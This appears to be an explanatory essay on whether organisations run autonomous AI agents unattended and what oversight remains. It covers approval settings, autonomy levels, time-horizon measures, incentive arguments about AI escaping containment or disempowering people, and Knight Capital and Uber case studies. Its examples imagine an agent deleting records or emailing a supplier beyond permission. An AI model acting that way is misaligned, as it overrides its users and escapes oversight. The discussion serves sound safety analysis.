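# Would organisations leave autonomous AI systems running unsupervised, and what happens to oversight when they do?

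## What it means for an AI system to run unsupervised

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal by repeatedly using tools to do things such as run code, send messages or edit files. Companies sell agents that write software, browse the web and handle office routines, and a person can start one and leave it working. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a loss of control, in which people could regain control of an AI system only at extreme cost or not at all, would probably require the system to operate on its own for an extended period. The report lists three conditions for such a loss. The system must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to use that ability, and people must deploy it somewhere that gives it the access and opportunity to do harm.

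One objection to the condition about deployment is that a dangerous AI would have to act alone for a long time, and no sensible organisation would build such a system and then stop watching it. This objection goes back to debates on whether people could keep a powerful AI confined. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a serious version of it in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They predict that poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth a business's money, so market forces, with some help from regulation, will keep people in charge.

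This objection matters more than it used to, because lack of ability is becoming a weaker safeguard. In February 2026 the Safety Report still judged that agents could not operate autonomously for as long as a loss of control would require. By May METR, a Berkeley research group that tests AI models, was warning that its estimates for the strongest models went beyond what its test tasks could measure.

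The objection treats three separate questions as one: whether organisations let agents act for long periods with nobody approving or watching, what oversight remains when they do, and how much the risk changes. A company might leave an agent running all weekend with little added risk if the machine has no network connection and holds nothing valuable. Another company might have an engineer approve every step of an agent that handles payments and still carry more risk, if the engineer has stopped reading. The Safety Report ties the severity of a failure to how critical the surrounding systems are, what the agent can reach, and which actions it has permission to take, none of which can be determined from running time alone.

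### The cycle inside an agent

Researchers do not agree on a definition of "agent". In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) look for four properties instead of choosing a definition: some autonomy, the ability to pursue complex goals, direct effects on an environment, and enough generality to handle vague instructions. The cycle that drives an agent is easier to define.

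Suppose a developer wants to replace an outdated payment library throughout her company's software. At 6 p.m. she gives the job to a coding agent, tells it to make sure the tests pass, and goes home. She looks at the result at 9 a.m.

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes what happens in between. An ordinary program around the model, called the harness, starts a history that contains only the task. It sends the model this history and a list of available tools. If the model's response requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the history and sends the longer history back. If the response doesn't request a tool, the harness treats it as the final answer and stops. In the developer's case, the model might first request a search for the old library's name, then open the files, edit one, run the tests, get an error message and edit again. The whole cycle takes only 18 lines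 of code in the research prototype that *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) presents.

No step in the cycle needs a person. *Agentic Much?* (2026) lists asking the user for permission as an optional step before the harness runs a sensitive tool. According to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), users can choose, for each tool, to always allow it, be asked each time, or forbid it. The harness commonly asks about anything outside a default scope, such as a command not on an approved list.

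If the developer's agent reaches an unlisted command at 6:20 p.m., it stops and waits until 9 a.m. To have the work finished by morning, she has to lengthen the list before she leaves or switch on auto-approve, a setting that lets the agent act without asking her each time. Either choice sets up an unattended run, a period in which an agent acts while no person approves or watches its actions as they happen.

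### What a person can still stop

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses "human oversight" broadly, to mean any mechanism by which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before the agent takes it. With a human on the loop, the agent acts without approval while a person watches and can step in. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. If the person leaves, an agent that needs approval can't act, but one that doesn't need it keeps running. For example, a company has a human on the loop if a colleague on the night shift has the agent's log open and can kill the process. If that colleague goes home at midnight, the agent continues with nobody watching.

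Automated monitoring means software, often another AI model, that reads an agent's actions and flags some of them for people. Its usefulness depends on where the flags go. If an odd database command at 11 p.m. triggers a call to an on-call engineer, somebody may get there in time. If the flag goes into a queue that the developer opens at 9 a.m., it only helps her decide what to check first. Engineers can also have software block the action automatically, which may well prevent the damage but involves no person. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay lists automated judges of proposed actions and automatic circuit breakers among the available controls.

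After-the-fact review means checking a run's results or records once it has ended, and how much it can do depends on what has already taken effect. Baum and Laux argue that elapsed time matters less than whether someone can intervene before an output becomes effective. If the agent's new code sits in a separate copy and reaches customers only when the developer signs it off, she can still stop it when she reads it at 9 a.m. But if the agent also deleted some records from a live database and emailed a supplier, she is too late to prevent those actions and can only repair what is repairable and change the settings for next time.

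Finding such actions takes separate work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions over 22 minutes, of which only two changed anything outside the agent. One renamed an account and the other sent a message to the wrong person. A developer who checked only whether the new code worked would miss the email to the supplier. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people cannot reliably catch an agent's errors from its outputs alone, and so have to assess its conduct while it runs.

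A person can also set limits in advance and revise them after observing how the system behaves, which Baum and Laux call anticipatory oversight. The list of approved commands is an example. Baum and Laux think this form may stay workable for agents that act too fast for anyone to follow. It can rule out whole classes of action, but a list of commands cannot separate a sensible use of a permitted command from a harmful one. Similarly, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of a single command. If the developer read and approved the agent's plan at 5:55 p.m., she was in the loop for the plan but not for the commands that followed.

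"Unsupervised" can mean that nobody approves the agent's actions, even if a colleague watches all night. It can mean that nobody watches live, even if someone reads the log carefully in the morning. Or it can mean that nobody reviews the work at all, as when a developer sees that the tests pass and releases the code without ever opening the log. A manager may therefore be right that the company has human oversight even when the log shows no human involvement between 6 p.m. and 9 a.m. The old objection that organisations would not leave AI systems unsupervised is much more plausible if the word means no review than if it means no approval.

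### Five levels of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, arrange these possibilities on a scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the scale to sort companies' own agents by risk, and traces the idea to a ten-level scheme for remote control of undersea equipment and to the levels of driving automation. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and they name each level after the role left to the user. In their example, a user wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022, and the request, model and tools are the same at every level.

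| Level and user's role | The research agent of Feng and colleagues | The coding task left at 6 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and does the work; the agent suggests searches and summarises on request | Nothing happens before morning |
| 2. Collaborator | User and agent divide the tasks, and the user can take over the agent's share | The agent does its share, then waits |
| 3. Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's views; the user can pause it and request changes | The agent stops at the first question of preference |
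| 4. Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or reaches a consequential action | The agent runs until it meets such a point, perhaps all night |
| 5. Observer | The agent produces the full report alone; the user has a log and an off-switch | The agent runs to the end |

An agent can do much overnight only at the approver and observer levels. But the scale describes what a design allows the user to do, which may be more than the user actually does. A coding agent on auto-approve is not strictly at level 5, because Feng and colleagues reserve that level for agents that accept no input from the user, and the developer can type a correction at any time. She can't do that while she is asleep, so during those hours the agent is as unsupervised as one at level 5.

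Human approval can also involve little scrutiny. Feng and colleagues leave open how to stop approvers from rubber-stamping requests. Mitchell and colleagues call this problem approval fatigue, in which people who face many permission requests tend to grant them without reading them closely. Feng and colleagues observe that if a level-4 agent needs only one click to go and earn money, its risks are similar to those of a level-5 agent that does so on its own.

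### Three lengths of time

"A long time" is ambiguous as well. Suppose a skilled programmer would take six hours to replace the payment library. The agent finishes in seventy minutes, and the developer checks the result fifteen hours after she started it. People regularly confuse these three measures of the same piece of work.

The six hours are the kind of figure behind METR's time horizon, a measure introduced by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of their successful attempts. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human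 time. For a task that takes a person time t, the curve gives the chance of success as 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% horizon.

The figures have risen fast. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The 12-hour estimate has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, and METR now calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

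A 12-hour time horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people 12 hours. It does not mean that the model can run alone for 12 hours, a point that one of the measure's creators, writing for METR (2026), put first in a list of its limitations. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The confusion is common. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, describes the measure as the time horizons on which agents can "autonomously operate". The horizon also does not show how long a task an organisation can safely hand over, because half of all attempts at that length fail. METR (2026) notes that some work needs a success rate of 98% or more before automation is worthwhile.

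The seventy minutes are the run length, the clock time from start to stop. Run length is a poor guide to how much the agent did, because a faster model takes more actions in the same hour and a struggling one takes longer to finish a small job. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty.

The fifteen hours before anyone looks depend on office hours, on-call rotas and the length of the review queue. Neither METR's tests nor a record of run lengths captures this interval, though it may matter most for oversight. If the agent emailed the supplier at 6:40 p.m., the mistake went uncorrected for fourteen hours and twenty minutes, although the run was over by 7:10. An organisation that starts a seventy-minute run every evening and reads the logs on Fridays never has a long run, yet nobody checks its agents' actions for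 days.

### Autonomy as a setting

Feng and colleagues' central argument is that an agent's ability limits how much autonomy is useful, but people decide how much to grant. A very capable agent that must consult its user before each action has little autonomy, while an agent that has only a calculator and runs in the background all day has a lot of autonomy, even though it can do almost nothing. If that is right, part of an agent's autonomy should be visible without running it. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues score autonomy from the code that connects a model to its tools, based on the agent's possible impact and the oversight built in. Feng and colleagues reply that code does not show how users and agents interact in practice. For example, someone inspecting the developer's set-up would see that auto-approve is on, but not whether she reads the log.

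Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes autonomy as something the model, the user and the product determine together. The model may stop to ask a question, the user may interrupt or let it run, and the product supplies the defaults. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, requires the user to approve each action by default, so an overnight run usually starts with somebody changing a setting. Anthropic also believes that its models could handle more autonomy than they exercise, and calls the gap a deployment overhang. This is the judgement of a company that sells agents, but if the gap exists, unattended work can grow without better models, because users only have to change their settings.

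## The argument from incentives, and the replies to it

If one change of settings can turn a supervised agent into an unsupervised one, much depends on whether people have reasons to make the change. Writers on AI risk argued about this long before companies sold agents, and they mostly had in mind machines far more capable than any that then existed. They mostly explained why people would build systems that act instead of systems that advise. They gave fewer arguments for why people would then stop watching those systems, and a company can run an agent all night and still pay someone to monitor its log.

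### A machine that only advises

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. One of his objections was that the institute had neglected the difference between "tool" and "agent" AI. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a forum post devoted to this objection, reproduces his main example, Google Maps. The software scores possible routes on distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can take it, ask for another or ignore it.

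Karnofsky wrote that tools and agents both start by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given their data. A tool then summarises the calculation for its user, including the likely intermediate outcomes and other actions that scored well, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky believed that programmers could separate the calculation from the action in nearly all modern software, and so could always choose the tool version. For example, IBM's Watson answered aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have displayed its top candidate answers with a score for each. He expected advanced AI to take the tool form by default, and he saw no reason for such software to trick anyone.

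A tool in this sense is the strictest form of human in the loop, because a person carries out each action as well as approving it. But if carrying out the action is the only step that separates a tool from an agent, anyone who has the tool can automate that step. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of safety proposals, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) conclude that advice-only systems may be a useful stepping stone but cannot solve the problem alone, because people could convert them into agents fairly easily and many would want to.

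That turned out to describe language models well. A short program can turn one into a coding agent, and companies have been eager to sell such agents. In October 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #188* that OpenAI's Pro subscription now came with Dots, an "always-on" agent. Karnofsky's proposal is still feasible, but his forecast that tools would be the default now looks wrong.

### The person as bottleneck

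Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that organisations would leave AI systems running unsupervised, because people want results and advice is a substitute for them. A traveller who asks for directions, for example, really wants to be at the destination without driving there.

Gwern's argument about speed bears most directly on supervision. It rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much faster a process gets when only part of it speeds up. If a person accounts for a fraction f of the time a job takes, no improvement in the rest can make the whole job more than 1/f times as fast. His example is a trading program in which a human overseer causes half the delay. However fast the software becomes, the firm cannot trade more than twice as quickly as it does now.

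The same arithmetic applies to slower work. Suppose a coding agent works on a job for 70 minutes and its user spends another 10 minutes answering its requests for permission. The user accounts for an eighth of the 80 minutes. A new model then does the agent's part in 7 minutes, so the job takes 17 minutes with approvals and 7 without. The user now accounts for more than half of the time, though she does the same work as before. These figures assume she answers each request immediately.

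In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that speed rarely matters this much. Few tasks need superhuman reaction times, and where one does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate only the part that needs speed and people keep control of the whole system. This reply works well for the trading example but is weaker for office work, where the pressure to remove supervision comes more from wages than from speed. No company needs a new payment library in seven minutes, but one that pays an engineer to watch the agent write it saves much less than it hoped.

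Gwern also argues that people eventually add more errors than they remove. In "advanced chess", where players may consult a computer, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the software to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves the software suggested. By his account, from about 2007 games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square, and people now mainly prepare openings. Chess is a favourable case for him, though, because its rules are fixed, every game ends in a clear result, and a bad move can do no more than lose the game. An organisation that hands a customer database to an AI system has no such record of wins and losses from which to learn when its staff have begun to add more errors than they remove.

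The other half of Gwern's case is that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because choosing what to do helps a system to learn and reason. A medical trial that can stop once the data are clear may need only a fraction of the patients that a fixed trial does. A model that can decide which file to open next has a similar advantage over one that can only use what its user pasted in. Gwern also argues that an agent can do at least as well as a tool, because it can always just give advice, and that it will do better wherever acting helps.

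The proof depends on the agent having learned when to hold back, as Gwern himself says, and a cautious operator doubts that it has. The argument also supports less freedom than it first seems to. An agent gains most of these advantages from searching, reading and running tests inside a sealed copy of the system, none of which requires emailing a supplier without permission. So an organisation could accept everything Gwern says about intelligence and still require approval for the few actions that reach the outside world.

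He concedes that regulation, fear of very bad outcomes and worries about many systems failing together may slow or even stop the spread of agents. He claims only that there will always be pressure towards agents.

### Why people would let an AI act freely

In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Kaj Sotala responds to the common claim that AI cannot be a threat because people will keep it contained. He gives reasons why the owners of a confined AI might release it on purpose, and these reasons apply fairly well to the more ordinary question of what permissions to give an agent.

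Profit and competition give companies a reason to leave AI systems unsupervised. A company whose rivals let AI systems run their business may have to do the same to compete. Sotala accepts that a malfunction could seriously harm a large established firm, which should make it careful, but he thinks this caution gives startups an opening. He cites the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million to a software fault in 2012, as a sign that companies will accept such risks when the profits are large enough. He finds a similar move away from human approval in military systems.

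Others might release an AI because they think confinement is wrong, or because they are desperate. Somebody close to death, or on the losing side of a war, could reasonably gamble on a dangerous system that offered a small chance of rescue. These motives probably explain few decisions about office software, though a startup with a month's cash left is also desperate, if less so. Sotala's later summary, *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, adds criminals and terrorists, who are outside the scope of any claim about what a "sensible organisation" would do.

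His remaining reason, confidence, weakens the old objection the most. People may release a system because they believe it is too weak to do harm, or because they believe its aims are good. They can believe either without being reckless. A well-run company with careful engineers may stop watching an agent after months without problems. That decision may be right, and even if it is wrong, sensible people could make it.

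Sotala's argument also requires only one organisation to free its AI, because a cautious group that contains its own does little good if another group sets one free. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 100 organisations has an independent 3% chance of dropping supervision. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%. This is enough to refute a claim that nobody would do it, but it does little to show how common the practice is, since on the same figures 97 of the 100 are expected to keep supervising. Whether the other three matter depends on what their agents can access.

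People can also stay formally in charge while the AI makes the decisions. Sotala and Yampolskiy write that a person may lack the time, opportunity, motivation, intelligence or confidence to check a machine's advice. They cite a warning from earlier writers on computer ethics about APACHE, a program that advised doctors on treatment. As doctors came to trust the program, they could begin to follow its recommendations routinely and find them hard to challenge, until it in effect dictated clinical decisions. Fear of blame adds to the pressure to defer. A bureaucrat who follows procedure to the letter has an excuse when things go wrong, and following the computer may be an even better one. In a later summary, Sotala imagines a corporate AI adviser that has never been wrong, so nobody will risk their job by rejecting its advice.

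Gwern makes much the same point against tools, observing that users check tools less as they trust them more. If so, Karnofsky's design protects people only while the tool is unreliable enough to keep them alert. This is a claim about how people behave, so experiments can test it, unlike a forecast about whole markets.

### Whether the work needs agents at all

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the most careful statement of the incentive argument, though it also lists many reasons to doubt it. Carlsmith thinks people will probably have strong incentives to build systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. Many things people want done, such as running a research programme or selling a product, seem to require choosing actions by their expected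 results. Training a general planner may also be the cheapest way to automate many tasks, including some that do not strictly need one. Planning may also emerge in a sophisticated system even if no one aimed for it.

Carlsmith puts most weight on usefulness, and says he would be substantially comforted to learn that such systems had no special advantage. He then gives reasons they might not have one. Translation and protein classification do not seem to require planning. Specialised systems often do better than general ones, as specialised workers do in a factory. Above all, his impression is that people have often been wrong to infer that machines will need an ability because humans use it for the same task. The self-driving cars of 2021, for instance, had little of the broad understanding of their surroundings that one might have expected them to need.

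He also describes how a company might automate a chief executive's planning by combining several systems, none of which is a planner on its own. One system proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into smaller jobs. K. Eric Drexler developed this idea at length in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), where he pictures advanced AI as a collection of services, each with a bounded task, instead of one agent with open-ended goals. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in a 2022 essay that people who use AI systems for short, specific tasks could compete with a system that has its own long-term goals.

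A modular design matters for oversight because it has natural places for a person. The company could give the third job, judging whether a plan is legal and ethical, to a panel of people. Carlsmith expects pressure to automate everything, including the panel's job, as machines get faster and people slow them down more, though he cites Drexler as disagreeing. Carlsmith also observes that a person who does not really constrain the system could just as well be replaced by a machine.

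Companies now sell general-purpose agents in quantity, so there is little reason left to doubt that people want them. But agents sold in 2026 often work as Drexler described, with a bounded task, a fixed set of tools and an end. A run that replaces one software library and stops is closer to a service than to a machine with long-term goals. A bounded task is also easier to leave unattended because it looks harmless. Specialisation may therefore reduce the damage an agent can do without making anyone more likely to supervise it.

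### Whether poor control is bad for business

Carlsmith himself raises the commercial objection. If engineers could not build planes that reliably stay up, he writes, we would expect to see people not flying rather than endless crashes. Nobody will make money from a cleaning robot that kills the customer's cat. He also puts the direct cost to Boeing of the 737 MAX crashes at about $20 billion, with tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

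He concludes that companies are unlikely to deploy systems that plainly misbehave, and that the danger lies with systems that do well in testing but later fail in circumstances the tests did not cover. Such systems are attractive to buyers, and the commercial objection barely applies to them because a buyer cannot avoid a fault that has not yet appeared.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay relies more heavily on the commercial objection, but they do not expect a person to approve every action. They write that requiring such approval throws away most of the benefit of automation, so it either turns the person into a rubber stamp or loses out to a less safe product. They agree with Gwern on this but disagree with him about what follows. They expect organisations to fill the gap with audits, live monitoring that calls in a person when something looks wrong, tight limits on access, and actions that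 staff can reverse. They predict that a growing share of human jobs will consist of such work. They say organisations will be constantly tempted to hand an agent a whole large task, but the risks of losing control will discourage them from doing so.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is the self-driving car industry, where they believe safety did much to determine which companies succeeded or failed. Waymo expanded cautiously and leads the field in safety. Cruise moved more aggressively, lost its licence and closed. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax, and Uber had to sell it. Tesla faces lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, and the outcome is still open.

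The comparison is encouraging, but four companies are a small sample, and conditions in that industry are unusually good for safety. Crashes happen in public, it is usually clear whose car was involved, and officials can take away a licence. When an office agent makes a wrong change to a record, the customer may not notice for months and may never learn that an agent did it. The government also had to step in to revoke Cruise's licence, so the case is better evidence for markets combined with regulation than for markets alone.

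In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe races to the bottom on safety as extremely common, and give examples from American garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and early aviation. Companies in these industries could push the costs of an accident onto workers and customers, who could not easily judge the danger beforehand. The races ended when regulation made the companies bear these costs. The claim that poorly controlled AI makes no business sense therefore holds where the business bears the cost of its errors and can foresee them. The essay also excludes military AI from its analysis.

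Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) later shifted the position's emphasis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, restating its core as a claim about causes: AI does good or harm when people deploy it, so individuals, companies and governments have many chances to shape the result. They add that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, and should, so that it cannot remove them by improving itself. Much of the argument now depends on people keeping those limits in place, and the owner of a permission list, for example, can delete it.

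In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan set out four theses. They consider advanced AI transformative. They expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects on society more than the speed of technical progress does. They think existing institutions provide stability but need serious reform. They want a broad set of defences in which resilience, currently the most neglected, becomes central. They do not predict in any of the four theses that market forces will keep people in control, and their call for reform suggests less confidence that organisations will manage unaided.

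Slow organisational change could help or hinder oversight. A bank that takes three years to approve any new software will not have unattended agents next month. But one engineer can switch on auto-approve in seconds, while useful monitoring requires budgets, staff and agreement between departments. In a slow-moving organisation, agents may well be running unattended before the oversight that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to accompany them is in place.

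Kapoor and colleagues also see a widening gap between what AI can do on tasks where success is easy to verify and what it can do on open-ended ones. This probably matters for supervision. If a set of tests reliably shows whether the work is good, an organisation can check it cheaply afterwards. When judging the work takes an expert several hours, checking is expensive and errors are harder to see, so organisations are most tempted to skip checks on the tasks that agents do worst.

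### The cost of watching one run

A simple decision rule brings these disagreements together. It is an illustration, and all of its figures are invented. Let s be the cost of supervising a run, d the extra probability of a serious failure if nobody supervises, L the loss from such a failure, and k the share of that loss that the operator bears. An operator who minimises expected cost drops supervision when

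s > d × L × k.

Suppose an engineer's time to follow one run costs $40, an unwatched run is 2 percentage points more likely to fail, and a failure costs $10,000. An operator that bears the whole loss will supervise the run, because spending $40 avoids an expected loss of $200. If customers and suppliers absorb most of the damage and the operator bears only 10%, supervision saves the operator $20, which is less than it costs, so the operator drops it. Supervision pays for itself only when the operator bears more than 20% of the loss.

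A more reliable agent also removes the operator's incentive to supervise. If the operator bears the whole loss but the extra probability of failure falls to 0.2%, supervision is again worth $20 to the operator and costs $40. The $40 saved exceeds the whole expected loss of $20, so supervision would have wasted money. By contrast, when the operator bears only 10% of the loss, it saves $40 by not supervising, but the total expected loss rises by $200, of which other people bear $180. So the fact that an organisation has stopped supervising does not show that it has behaved badly, or even that people are worse off overall.

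Better reliability does not guarantee lower total harm, however. A company that makes 1,000 unwatched runs at the 2% rate can expect 20 extra failures. It can expect the same number at 0.2% if cheaper and better agents lead it to make 10,000 runs. It may also give a reliable agent more valuable work. If the possible loss rises to $100,000, supervision is worth $200 again even at 0.2%. An operator who follows the rule would then bring the engineer back, but one who has already dismantled the night shift may not.

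The quantity d depends on the supervisor as well as the agent. Suppose an agent fails on 2.5% of unwatched runs. An attentive engineer who catches four failures in five lowers that rate by 2 percentage points, which is worth $200 a run to a fully liable operator. A bored engineer who catches one in ten lowers it by only 0.25 points, which is worth $25, less than the $40 wage. Approval fatigue can thus make it rational to remove the approver. The financial figures alone don't show whether supervision adds little because the supervisor has stopped reading or because the agent no longer needs supervision.

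Operators also have options between an engineer and no monitoring. Suppose automated monitoring costs $2 a run and prevents half of the extra failures, while the engineer prevents all of them. The operator's expected cost per run is then as follows.

| Extra failure and operator's share | Nobody watches | Automated monitoring | Engineer watches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, operator bears all | $200 | $102 | $40 |
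| 2%, operator bears 10% | $20 | $12 | $40 |
| 0.2%, operator bears all | $20 | $12 | $40 |

Monitoring is the cheapest choice in both cases where the engineer does not pay. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's position, since it suggests that organisations which stop approving actions will often put something in place of approval. But the replacement may not be very good. In the middle row, half of the extra failures still occur, at an expected cost of $100 a run, and people other than the operator pay $90 of that.

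### What the rule leaves out

Competition is the largest omission from this calculation. If waiting for an engineer would also lose the operator $170 of business, supervision costs $210 in total, and even a fully liable operator stops supervising. Here a rival's decision changes the result, although the agent is the same. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025), extends this reasoning from firms to societies. In its account, companies and states that keep slower or costlier people in their decisions are outcompeted by those that replace them, so human influence can shrink even though hardly anybody wants it to.

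Concern for reputation gives operators a reason to supervise their agents. Boeing lost money on cancelled orders as well as on compensation to crash victims, so an operator can lose more than the direct cost of an accident. But customers can punish a failure only if they hear of it and know who was responsible. Insurance that pays for every accident weakens the reason to prevent one, though an insurer can restore it by charging more for unsupervised agents. The law may also require supervision whether or not it is profitable.

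A company's assets also limit the share k, whatever a court orders. A startup with $1 million in assets that causes $50 million of damage can pay for at most 2% of it. This supports Sotala's remark about startups better than an appeal to their boldness does, because a small company has less to lose from the same failure. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about the opposite case, a firm so large that its eventual bankruptcy would be little consolation for the damage it had done.

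Adding up separate runs also hides failures that happen together. Many companies use the same few models, so one fault could affect thousands of agents on the same night. Even if each operator estimated its own risk correctly, the total could be far worse than the sum of their estimates, because operators would all need engineers, backups and insurers at once. Carlsmith makes the related point that small risks that individual actors accept can add up to a catastrophe that no single decision caused.

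Operators can also make honest mistakes about how often an agent fails. The rule uses the true probability of failure, but an operator has only an estimate, which experience corrects slowly. If an unwatched agent fails on 2% of its runs, about 36% of careful operators (0.98^50) would see no failures in the first 50 runs, and some would conclude that the agent was far safer than it is. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a critical reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, quotes their example of a sepsis-prediction program made by the medical software company Epic. The program seemed highly accurate in the company's own checks, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors far too many false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why risky fields adopt AI slowly, but it also shows that hospitals started using the program before anyone knew how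 badly it performed.

This argument shows that an organisation need not be foolish to leave an agent unwatched. A fully liable operator with accurate figures will do so whenever watching costs more than it saves, and operators who bear less of the loss will do so sooner. How many organisations are in that position depends on the values of s, d, L and k, which cannot be found by argument alone. Competition does not determine the outcome either. Carlsmith points out that drug companies compete fiercely to be first but have not, on the whole, abandoned safety, possibly because law and liability hold them to a minimum standard. The steamboat owners on Narayanan and Kapoor's list also competed, and regulators had to intervene.

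## How other industries removed the human operator

Organisations were deciding whether to pay for human operators long before companies sold AI agents. If the incentive argument is right, they should have removed operators where waiting for a person was slow or expensive, and kept them where employing them cost little compared with the accidents they prevented. Share trading, driverless taxis and air defence fit the first part of this prediction, and airliners fit the second. These four industries can show how organisations remove operators, but they are too few to show how often it happens.

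### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Brokers automated the handling of share orders because software was faster and cheaper than people. Knight Capital, an American broker, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order-routing program, SMARS, split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent those to the exchanges without anyone approving each one. On 1 August 2012 SMARS malfunctioned for 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes the failure and puts the loss at more than $460 million, somewhat above the $440 million often quoted. Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

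Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. A counter stopped Power Peg from sending child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the yes-or-no setting that had switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. No second person checked the technician's work, and Knight did not require anyone to.

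Starting at 8:01 a.m. that day, an internal system sent staff 97 emails naming the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened at 9:30, orders with the reused setting activated the old code on the eighth server. Without its counter, the server kept sending child orders for parent orders it had already filled. It produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

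Knight had humans on the loop, and senior staff saw a large position build up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the monitoring tool raised no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and lagged when volumes were high. Knight had not connected the limit to the router, so exceeding it did not stop trading. Engineers looked for the fault while the router went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which caused those servers to malfunction too. Knight had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

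The market access rule that Knight broke was already in force before the accident. The SEC adopted it in November 2010, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011. It requires controls that stop an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, has a price or size that is out of range, or looks like a duplicate. It doesn't require a person to approve orders. Brokers must also review the controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify them every year. Knight's reviews mostly listed the controls it already had. In October 2011 the firm lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used leftover test data by mistake, and it fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could send bad orders.

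Knight paid $12 million, less than 3% of what it lost in the market, to settle what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. The case suggests that companies are not always careful, even when they bear the cost of their own errors. Some other traders got worse prices that morning, but Knight bore most of the damage, which a second technician could have prevented for perhaps an hour's wages. Knight had never considered in its reviews how much a malfunctioning router could cost.

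### From safety drivers to remote assistance

Developers of driverless cars at first kept a safety driver at the wheel, ready to take over. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver aboard killed a woman who was walking across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The automated system was in control, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The car's sensors detected the woman about six seconds before the impact, but the software did not brake. Uber had disabled the emergency braking and said the driver was supposed to step in, according to KQED's *Uber Self-Driving Car Had Disabled Emergency Brake System Before Fatal Crash*. The driver had been looking at her phone. She had been operating the car for only about 19 minutes, according to the NTSB. Experiments on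 people who monitor automation have found similar lapses in attention.

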